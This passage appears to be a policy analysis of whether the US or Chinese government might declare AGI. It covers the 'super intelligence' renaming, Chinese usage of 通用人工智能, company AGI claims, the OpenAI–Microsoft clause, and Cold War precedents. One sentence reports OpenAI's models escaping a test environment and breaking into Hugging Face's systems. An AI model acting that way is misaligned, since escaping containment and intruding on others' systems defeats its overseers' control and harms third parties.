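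But the new name already gives him much of that credit. He can speak of an era of super intelligence under his presidency, and no physicist or testing company can prove him wrong, because the definition is so easy to meet. If he declared AGI, they could contradict him. The renaming may therefore have made him less interested in declaring AGI, although he enjoys making large claims and may want to make this larger one too.

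An official announcement that one of the companies had built AGI could be worth a great deal to that company. In late September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock market listing laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. But five of the six companies that signed the accord compete to build frontier models, so a president who honoured one would anger the other four. He could avoid this by crediting American industry as a whole, as the September order does, but then there would be no particular system to test.

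A declaration would also draw attention to the companies' own warnings. Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Many people can ignore such a warning while the danger seems distant, but they might find that harder if the president announced that machines could match people at most cognitive tasks.

Voters' fears are another reason for caution about announcing AGI. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) described the renaming as part of an effort by Trump and technology executives, including those at Nvidia, to change how the public sees AI. If that is right, the White House thinks AI has an image problem, which an AGI announcement could easily make worse. Human-level AI sounds like something that could replace the listener, whereas "super intelligence" sounds like a better tool. Trump himself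 showed some unease in December, saying the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

Opponents are ready to use any such announcement. In the same week, Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" and asked Congress to pause advanced development. A campaign called Team Human is demanding an international agreement to slow AI down. It is hard to tell from these examples how most voters feel, but they show that people who want to pause or slow AI would repeat a president's declaration most loudly, to support their case.

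The administration's dislike of regulation also gives it a reason not to declare AGI. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the signing, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Kratsios had told the Security Council much the same a few days earlier. That position would be harder to defend if the government itself announced that a company had built a machine as capable as a person, because a one-page voluntary accord would then look like a very light response. An administration that wanted strict controls could declare early to build support for them, but the current one has shown no sign of wanting them.

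Continuing to claim the lead therefore seems safer for this administration than declaring AGI. A Chinese declaration could change that, because officials who had called their country the undisputed winner would have to explain why China had reached AGI first. They could dispute the claim or declare AGI themselves. They could also cite the September order and argue that America had entered the era of super intelligence months or years before China reached even AGI. That argument would be weak, given how the order defines super intelligence, but officials could make it quickly and without new evidence.

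## What the Chinese government has said about AGI

China's central government does not appear to have declared AGI, and its main policy documents barely mention it. When they do, they use the term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), which combines 人工智能, "artificial intelligence", with 通用, which can mean either "general" or "general-purpose". The phrase can therefore refer to AGI or to any AI that does several kinds of work, such as a chatbot that writes both letters and code.

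*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, an analysis by the newsletter AI Safety in China, warns that the Chinese term 通用人工智能 does not necessarily carry the connotations of the English "AGI". If a Chinese minister said that the country had achieved 通用人工智能, the minister could be making a historic claim or describing software that DeepSeek has already released for free. Foreign governments would have to choose a translation, probably within hours, and headline writers would tend to prefer the more dramatic one.

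### National documents since 2017

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It's unclear whether that goal included AGI. In a forum discussion titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one commenter said that 通用人工智能 has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017, but is better translated as "general-purpose" AI than as AGI. Beijing's priorities and spending at the time support that translation. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, the priorities were facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and industrial automation. Beijing's AI "megaproject" spent about $300 million on dozens of small research projects.

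The Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership body, used the term 通用人工智能 in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became famous. It stressed developing this kind of AI and the need for an "innovation ecosystem" around it. Party media often explain such announcements afterwards. A couple of months later, an opinion article in People's Daily, the party's newspaper, referred to the meeting and contrasted specialised AI with 通用 AI, which it described as systems that can do multiple tasks and were still at an early stage. This is fairly good evidence that the leaders had something like ChatGPT in mind, although the article doesn't show what they discussed in private.

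In February 2025 the People's Daily published a bolder article by Gao Wen, a laboratory director who had once briefed Xi Jinping on AI. Gao wrote of a transition from "weak AI to strong AI" and called AI a "strategic commanding height" in great-power competition. "Strong AI" is much closer to the English idea of AGI. But Gao is a scientist, and his article shows only that the idea was respectable in the party's newspaper.

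The industry ministry's response to the Politburo was modest. It made 通用人工智能 a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of about 100,000.

Two policies from 2025 concern AI more broadly. In July, Premier Li Qiang announced a global AI governance plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in The Wire China that the plan called for international solidarity, common technical standards, and AI that is safe, reliable, controllable and fair. The plan gave other governments a reason to work with Beijing whether or not China led in AI.

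The other policy, "AI Plus", is meant to put AI into industry, science, consumer products and public services. In *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), China's State Council set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new AI-equipped devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet both targets with its current models, and could miss them even after building AGI if few people used it.

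The clearest reference to AGI is in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030 and came out in March 2026. A sentence encouraging work on AI agents, robots and other technologies ends with a call to "explore" development paths for AGI, which can also be translated as "general-purpose AI" (探索通用人工智能发展路径). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. That is true only if the 2017 term meant something else or the earlier plans don't count as consequential.

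The wording is cautious. AI Safety in China points out that "exploring pathways" implies neither a near-term date nor confidence in any one approach. The forum post noted that AGI gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document and concluded that the drafters probably didn't understand its importance. They may instead have understood its importance but doubted that AGI was close. The Wire China reported in 2025 that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers thought current methods were a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it.

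Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", although Chinese companies had developed seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models at the time. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also sees AI adoption across the economy as the plan's main focus. The plan's drafters used stronger language about semiconductors, calling for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls.

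### Local plans and a virtual child

Local governments have used the term more freely. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have announced measures for 通用人工智能 that pool computing power and data for research on large models. Some of the measures also cover brain-inspired AI and systems that reason about cause and effect. ChinaTalk found that the details mostly concern healthcare, government services, city management and self-driving cars.

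Wuhan has AGI initiatives too. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a strategy of exposing AI to a real city's problems to make it more general. Elsewhere, local officials seem to follow the national adoption targets. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) repeats the 90% target for 2030 and adds a target of more than 250 billion yuan for the size of the city's core AI industry.

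In January 2024 the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which the city government supports, presented Tong Tong (通通), a simulated little girl, as the world's first 通用智能人, roughly a "general intelligent agent". This is probably the closest that a state-backed Chinese body has come to claiming AGI. Tong Tong lived in a virtual home, where she straightened a crooked picture and wiped up spilled milk without being told to. BIGAI compared her abilities with those of a child of three or four.

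Tong Tong's designers wanted her to choose her own tasks, which most AI systems of the time did not do. But a toddler's abilities in a simulated flat are far below any definition of AGI based on adult abilities. An institute in Beijing can evidently announce a "general" intelligence without committing the state to anything. The central government didn't adopt the claim about Tong Tong as a national achievement, and the RAND forecasters' question still recorded no Chinese declaration almost two years later.

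### Is China racing to AGI?

ChinaTalk presented the dispute over whether China is racing to beat the United States to AGI as a conversation between a Believer and a Skeptic. Their evidence dates from early 2025.

The Believer relies on the Politburo's wording, Gao's article and the local measures, as well as AI funding and DeepSeek's access to China's leaders. DeepSeek's founder met both Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of the company's breakthrough. The state-owned Bank of China promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years. Alibaba committed 380 billion yuan to computing infrastructure over three years, more than its total capital investment in the previous decade. The Believer thinks China would already have built enormous computing clusters if American export controls had not kept it from getting the chips.

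The Skeptic replies that most of this is support for AI in general. The Bank of China's funding also covers robots, new materials and biomanufacturing. Xi and Li meet many companies, and hardware makers got the best seats at Xi's meeting. Regulators made Baidu wait months to release its chatbot to the public, which would be odd if China were in a race. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the party's science and technology commission, said China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer dismisses his statement as diplomatic language meant to avoid alarming Washington.

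Their most useful disagreement is about chips. By one estimate, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000. They were spread across many small data centres, and many sat underused. The Skeptic argues that a government or investor who expected AGI soon would have concentrated them. The argument is good, but it assumes that Beijing could easily have done so. Lin's account of provinces backing rival companies against Beijing's wishes suggests that the central government may instead have less control over the chips than outsiders suppose.

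ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the better case, especially about the government. It said a sudden concentration of resources and a change in official tone would be signs of a shift. Since then, the five-year plan has mentioned 通用人工智能, and by June 2026 a state-backed fund was leading talks on a large investment in DeepSeek, but neither amounts to a national AGI project.

Later studies still disagree. Kyle Chan (2026) told a US congressional committee in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. He thinks they want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in factories, hospitals, schools and laboratories. In his testimony, which Brookings published as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, he attributes China's focus on efficiency, adoption and robotics to Beijing's priorities as well as to the shortage of chips.

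Robots are a priority of the five-year plan and of a new $138 billion national venture fund. The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chan uses the phrase "Manhattan Project-like" to describe China's effort to make its own semiconductors.

CSET takes nearly the opposite view and argues that China "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". It says the government promotes practical AI while also pursuing AGI through large language models, brain-inspired systems, brain-computer interfaces and robots. Several leading Chinese scientists consider "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world, the most likely route to an early form of AGI. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) calls it a critical pathway to AGI.

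Chan and CSET partly draw on the same evidence about robots. A new humanoid robot factory could serve industrial policy, AGI research or both, so the number of robots or the amount spent on them can't establish the government's aim. The five-year plan mentions embodied AI and 通用人工智能 in the same sentence, which gives CSET some support. But scientists' hopes for a technology are weak evidence of why the government funds it, particularly when robots would be useful anyway to a manufacturing country with an ageing population.

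In an August 2026 study, CNAS looked at China through four "lenses", alternative interpretations of whether and how far the country is pursuing AGI. It concluded that the best description was a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. This is probably the most accurate verdict, because the ministries, provinces and companies involved want different things. For now, Beijing seems to be keeping AGI open as a research option without organising its AI policy around it.

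### What the companies want

Chinese founders are much more direct about AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Yan Junjie of MiniMax compared the road to it with the Long March, the Communist army's retreat in the 1930s. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), spoke of planning for AGI with the aim of leading the world.

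Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI the company's "ultimate goal" and loosely defined it as AI that could perform more than 80% of human capabilities. That is a lower bar than many other definitions set, so Alibaba could claim AGI sooner than a company with a stricter definition. Robin Li of Baidu said that the most powerful AI was still far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to get there.

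Chan's *Does China care about AGI?* contrasts this open talk among Chinese executives and researchers with policymakers' apparent lack of interest in an AGI race. The founders also have investors and recruits to impress, so a company will probably be the first in China to claim AGI.

### Official reactions to American statements in 2026

A reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about US officials' use of "super intelligence", the new American name for AI, to describe the results of Xi's September visit to Washington. In the ministry's answer of 26 September, published as Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), a spokesperson said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the wording, but continued to say "artificial intelligence" (人工智能).

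Trump signed the order on the new name three days later, so the ministry was responding to the officials' wording, not the order. In the rest of the answer, reported in ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the spokesperson suggested that countries talk further and seek consensus as the technology develops. Beijing treated the term as a matter of vocabulary and did not challenge it as a claim about what the United States had built. The ministry also had good reason to be courteous so soon after a summit, so it might respond differently to an explicit American declaration of AGI.

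The Chinese government responded more sharply to American calls to slow down. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reported that Amodei also warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and called for continued limits on chip sales to China. Two days later the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Xinhua published the official English version in *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

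Guo went into more detail the next day, according to Guancha's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026). He said that the faster AI advances, the more precise regulation must be and the sooner governments must improve measures against losing control of it. He pointed to a new version of China's AI safety framework, released the day before, and said a few countries or companies could not solve the problem alone. He wanted the United Nations to be the main forum. He did not say in either answer whether China would slow down.

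The ministry took a similar position in June, when another spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that AI should not become an "arena of confrontation", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, has also called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. These officials presented AI as both a shared danger and a shared benefit, and none of them described a race to AGI that China intends to win.

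State media and the experts they quote were more suspicious. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, dismissed Amodei's essay in an editorial. It later collected expert opinions in an article that Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, republished as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, expected no company to really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade saw the safety argument as a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not produced an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade institute, blamed American zero-sum thinking.

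These remarks don't bind the government, but the newspaper is unlikely to have printed them if they had seriously offended the government. China would probably respond to a US declaration of AGI in a similar way, with careful statements from the ministry and doubts about American motives in the newspapers.

Jiang Yuhao, a scholar writing in a Chinese policy journal after Trump's order, was more interested in whether AI was useful. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarises his argument that a new name does not solve AI's economic problems. He says that productivity gains have stayed mainly within the technology industry, that AI handles written, repetitive tasks much better than the unwritten skills of a factory worker, and that a few large companies steer research towards replacing labour. He offers "AI Plus" as part of the remedy.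 Some of his argument looks dated because AI's mathematical results of 2026 went beyond repetitive tasks, but his point about factory skills is harder to dismiss. Like Beijing, Jiang judges AI by what it does for the economy.

### Beijing's reasons to declare or stay quiet

Prestige is the obvious reason to declare AGI. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) quotes an audience member at a Washington event who said that, in Xi's place, he would find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable". Announcing AGI first would be the most dramatic way to show that the United States no longer led.

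An announcement could also show that American export controls had failed, if the developer had trained the system on Chinese chips. That is becoming more plausible, since domestic chips made up nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to figures Chan cites, and Huawei made about half of those sales. But if the developer had used smuggled Nvidia chips or rented them abroad, the announcement would mainly show Washington which gaps in the controls to close.

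China might also use AGI to win support abroad. In July 2026 Xi gave the keynote at a Shanghai conference that launched WAICO, a new international AI organisation whose 29 founding signatories include no major Western democracy. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), he emphasised open-source AI and described AI as a public good. Releasing an AGI that poorer countries could download would strongly support that message, but it would also make the AGI available to the United States, and Beijing has been considering limits on exports of its best models. Chinese laboratory leaders at the conference said they had felt no government pressure to close their models.

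China has a strong reason to stay silent about AGI, because an announcement could provoke an American response. Amodei and others already cite China's progress when they argue for tighter chip controls, and an official claim of AGI would greatly strengthen their case. CNAS recommends that Washington run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first. A Chinese security official who read those recommendations would want to hide the system for as long as possible.

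An announcement could frighten Chinese workers too. Wu argues that AGI would create the largest industry in the world because it could do most human work, and wages make up half of the world's economic output. That may excite investors, but it is an awkward message for a government that promises new jobs through its "AI Plus" policy. Beijing could announce AGI as a tool that helps workers, but many people would still wonder which workers it would replace.

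A declaration would add little to existing policy. News that a laboratory has passed a disputed test would not much help a mayor who must raise the use of AI agents to 90%. Claiming victory would also be awkward given Ding's promise not to join unrestrained competition and Guo's complaints about it. Beijing could change its language quickly, but so far it has had little reason to.

A premature Chinese declaration therefore seems unlikely, and nothing in the official record supports raising the earlier illustration's 15% figure for Beijing's willingness to announce a plausible system. A declaration in reply to an American one is easier to imagine. Beijing could say that China also has 通用人工智能, which would already be true under the modest translation, and leave foreign governments to decide how strong a claim it had made.

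## How earlier claims and surprises changed policy

No government has declared AGI, but companies have claimed it several times, and one commercial contract gave such a claim legal force. Governments have also had to respond to rivals' sudden technical successes. In each case it matters who could check the claim and what changed in the following year.

### Company claims of AGI

Vahid Kazemi, an OpenAI employee, claimed AGI in a post on X on 6 December 2024, a few days after the full release of OpenAI's o1 model. "In my opinion we have already achieved AGI," he wrote, according to Windows Central. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Employee Says They've "Already Achieved AGI"*, stressed Kazemi's caveat that the models were not yet better than any human at any task. Customers could try o1 themselves, but Kazemi hadn't said which tasks counted toward AGI.

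Kazemi was giving a personal opinion, and neither governments nor markets appear to have reacted. A blog post from that week, *Have We Achieved General AI* (2024), correctly predicted that the argument would go on for a long time. Two weeks after Kazemi's post, OpenAI previewed a stronger model, o3. Goldman (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'*, reported that o3's benchmark results immediately led people to ask whether it was AGI.

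In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia announced that "AGI is here, now". Sequoia Capital's *2026* calls agents that can work through long tasks "functionally AGI" and gives coding agents as the first example. A customer could check whether such an agent finished a job, but that would test its usefulness more than its generality. Sequoia also has a financial interest in the claim because it makes money from AI start-ups. No official response seems to have followed, and eight months later OpenAI's president still presented the arrival of AGI as news.

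Greg Brockman's claim carried more weight because his company had built the model. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, he said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He also said "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Forlini, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026). He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

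When a reporter asked OpenAI President Greg Brockman whether this was a formal declaration, he answered that AGI was now a "spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), who quotes the exchange from The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took the answer as proof that AGI had become a marketing term. Brockman had given a more thoughtful explanation in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and "it hasn't played out like that at all".

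Customers could test Astra once they had access, but OpenAI left out the most relevant evidence. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) reported that the launch materials had no score for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of the "economically valuable work" in its charter's definition of AGI.

The US government had reviewed Astra before the launch under its voluntary framework, and Brockman said officials requested no changes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, notes that the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. Neither process was designed to decide whether a model was AGI.

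### How experts, markets and governments responded

Experts disagreed about Astra, as they had about earlier models. Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang of Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived, and the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had already proposed a test of ten varied tasks, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours. According to the AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage would treat success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality.

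Nvidia's shares fell after Huang's new declaration of AGI. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counted two earlier declarations. After the one in March, when he defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, the shares fell 0.3%. On 8 September, the first trading day after his new post, they fell 2%. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI, rose 15%, and SoftBank, a large OpenAI investor, rose 2%. Investors seem to have treated Astra as good news for OpenAI's partners, but this is uncertain because OpenAI revealed its Navier–Stokes proof on the same day.

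The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that interest rates would be a better guide than share prices. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders must offer them more. In a standard economic model, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + γg

where ρ measures impatience, g is the expected growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is about 1, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about a point to real rates, which is Halperin's rule of thumb. If investors believed forecasts that AI would bring growth of 10% a year, real rates should be near 10%.

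Real rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021. Halperin attributes part of that rise to spending on data centres, but Astra added little. He also cited a paper by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which found that long-term Treasury yields have fallen by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases. Halperin reads this as disappointment, but it could also reflect investors moving into safe assets. Interest rates measure how much growth people expect, so they would hardly move after a real AGI arrived if investors expected it to spread slowly.

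No government appears to have endorsed or rejected Brockman's claim. Officials were responding that week to other events at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that a researcher had resigned from Anthropic over its race with OpenAI. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

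Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026) described criticism of Congress for ignoring the warnings. Trump's order renaming AI came in late September. By early October, according to Stan's *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (2026), Bessent was saying that the laboratories must own their risks and that Washington would propose an AI incident warning system with Beijing. Policy was moving quickly, but the AGI claim doesn't seem to have been the reason. Only three months have passed since Brockman spoke, so later effects are still possible.

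The sociologist of technology Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves offers one explanation for why such claims keep coming. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he argues that promises of AGI attract money and political attention partly because they are too vague and distant for anyone to check. Vague promises also survive disappointment better because their makers can redefine them. The paper interprets public statements and doesn't measure their effects, but its argument fits the commercial setting. Astra arrived ahead of a planned stock market listing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

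### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

Until April 2026, an AGI claim by OpenAI could have cost Microsoft a great deal. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the wording from there to its disappearance:

| Version | Who or what decided | What AGI would have triggered |
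|---|---|---|
| Original arrangement | OpenAI's board | Microsoft loses its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| 2023 agreement, as reported in December 2024 | A profit threshold of about $100 billion | The same loss, once OpenAI's systems could earn that much |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares, then an independent expert panel verifies | Microsoft's exclusivity, revenue share and research rights end |
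| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

The original version of the clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* reports that Microsoft could have lost access as soon as OpenAI declared AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that people saw the clause as leverage for OpenAI, and that Microsoft worried about a premature claim. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, and OpenAI alone could decide when Microsoft would lose much of the benefit.

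The profit threshold made the decision less arbitrary. According to documents described by The Information, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. An accountant could check past profits, but the clause was about what the systems could earn, which would still have left room for dispute. The threshold also had little to do with intelligence, since a narrow but very popular product could have met it.

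Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would still make the declaration, but a panel would have to confirm it. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* described this as ending the board's sole power to decide. The new terms also reduced the consequences of a declaration. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. The panel's confirmation would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments and Microsoft's exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. It would also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have expired in 2030.

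Six months later the companies replaced the AGI conditions with fixed dates and a cap on payments. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to Microsoft's announcement. The share stays at 20%, up to an undisclosed total (*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*). Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

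Neither company seems to have given a specific reason for dropping AGI from their agreement. OpenAI (2026) cited simplicity, flexibility and certainty. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), the change was at least the third since the start of 2025. OpenAI had meanwhile made deals with Microsoft's rivals. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and sell OpenAI's agent platform, and Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute the deal.

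*Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) quotes analysts who thought the new terms might also reassure regulators worried about lock-in. They also thought Microsoft wanted to depend less on OpenAI as it worked more with Anthropic. Both companies gained from removing the AGI test. Microsoft no longer had to fear a sudden declaration, and OpenAI could sell through any cloud without first persuading a panel.

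Brockman announced the AGI era just over four months later. Under the October terms, a formal declaration would have sent Astra to the panel and put the revenue share at stake, so his lawyers would probably have wanted more careful wording. This is only one case, and Astra's large improvement over its predecessors may also explain the announcement, but it suggests that people claim AGI more freely when the claim has no contractual consequences. The two companies also found it easier to agree on dates than to keep relying on a definition of AGI, even though both had good lawyers and wanted a workable contract.

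### The Soviet atomic test of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. Five days later an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive dust. Laboratories analysed the dust, and a panel led by the science administrator Vannevar Bush concluded that the Soviets had tested a bomb. On 23 September President Truman told the public there was evidence of "an atomic explosion" in the Soviet Union, but he didn't call it a bomb.

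In 1949, Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test before the Soviet government did. RAND's forecasting rules would not count an equivalent statement about a rival's AGI, but Truman's announcement had large effects. Two days later, the Soviet news agency TASS replied evasively, suggesting that foreigners might have noticed blasting for construction work. It also falsely claimed that the Soviet Union had possessed the atomic weapon since 1947. Stalin probably wanted to hide how few bombs he had, since the second Soviet test did not take place until 1951. Michael Gordin's history *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) treats the episode as a contest over information, in which each government tried to work out what the other knew.

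American intelligence had badly misjudged when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. A CIA memorandum of 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most likely. Analysts estimating when a secret Chinese project would reach AGI could easily be wrong by as much.

Truman ordered continued work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, although a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer had advised against a crash programme. In April his officials completed NSC-68, a secret paper that called for a large military build-up. The Soviet test was an important reason for both. But military spending rose steeply only after North Korea invaded the South in June, so the test can't explain all of the build-up.

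The physical evidence also did not convince everyone. In January 1953, a few days after leaving office, Truman told a reporter he was not convinced that the Soviets had a working bomb, although they had tested three by then and he had announced the first test himself. Foreign officials would find it easy to doubt an AGI claim based on benchmark scores.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

On 26 August 1957 TASS announced that the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile, but many people in the West doubted it. Six weeks later a rocket of the same type put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit, and radio amateurs around the world could pick up its signal. Sputnik did far more than the announcement to convince the public that Soviet missiles could reach America. This episode is probably the closest precedent for a disputed AGI declaration that later evidence makes believable.

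Soviet leaders seem to have underestimated the effect of the launch. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, gave it a modest front-page report, then switched to huge headlines the next day after seeing the foreign reaction. In Washington, President Eisenhower told reporters on 9 October that the satellite did not raise his worries about national security by "one iota". At a White House meeting the day before, a senior defence official had suggested that the Soviets had done America a favour by establishing that satellites could fly over other countries.

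Eisenhower had secret photographs from U-2 spy planes and good reason to think that the United States was not dangerously behind. Robert Divine's *The Sputnik Challenge* (1993) largely defends his judgement but faults him for failing to reassure the public. The Soviet Union launched a second, much larger satellite in November with a dog on board, and the rocket for America's first attempt exploded on the launch pad in December.

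Within a year of Sputnik, the United States had created NASA and the research agency now called DARPA. Congress had passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided roughly $1 billion over four years for subjects such as science, mathematics and foreign languages. Some of these ideas were older than Sputnik, but the satellite helped their supporters get them through Congress. Sputnik also led NATO to agree in December 1957 to base American medium-range missiles in Europe. Some of them went to Turkey and became part of the bargain that ended the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

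After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Americans feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. In August 1958 a US national intelligence estimate judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these fears by boasting that a single factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. His country had very few missiles that could reach the United States, but the bluff was hard to expose because Soviet society was so closed.

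The photographs that could have embarrassed Khrushchev were secret, and they covered too little of the Soviet Union to prove that no missiles were hidden elsewhere. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, used the supposed missile gap against Eisenhower's party in the 1960 election. Christopher Preble's *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004) shows how politically useful the issue was to him. Soon after Kennedy took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, and the White House disowned the remark.

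In March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and for the capacity to build Minuteman missiles twice as fast. That September, with better satellite photographs, a new estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The United States was well ahead, and a Pentagon official said so publicly in October, but the build-up continued. The false belief in a Soviet lead was only one cause, since military services and members of Congress had their own reasons to want the missiles. Many historians also think Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba the next year partly because his bluff about Soviet missile strength had been exposed.

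### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025 and published the weights, so anyone with enough hardware could test it. R1 performed close to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. The Nasdaq fell about 3%.

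Much of the alarm was about cost. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underneath R1, gave 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

The report stated that this figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments. Many people still compared it with the entire budgets of American laboratories. DeepSeek had published the figure in December, a month before the crash, so investors were reacting to new attention as well as new information. Outsiders could quickly confirm how well R1 worked but could only estimate what DeepSeek had spent. By July Nvidia was worth $4 trillion, more than before the fall.

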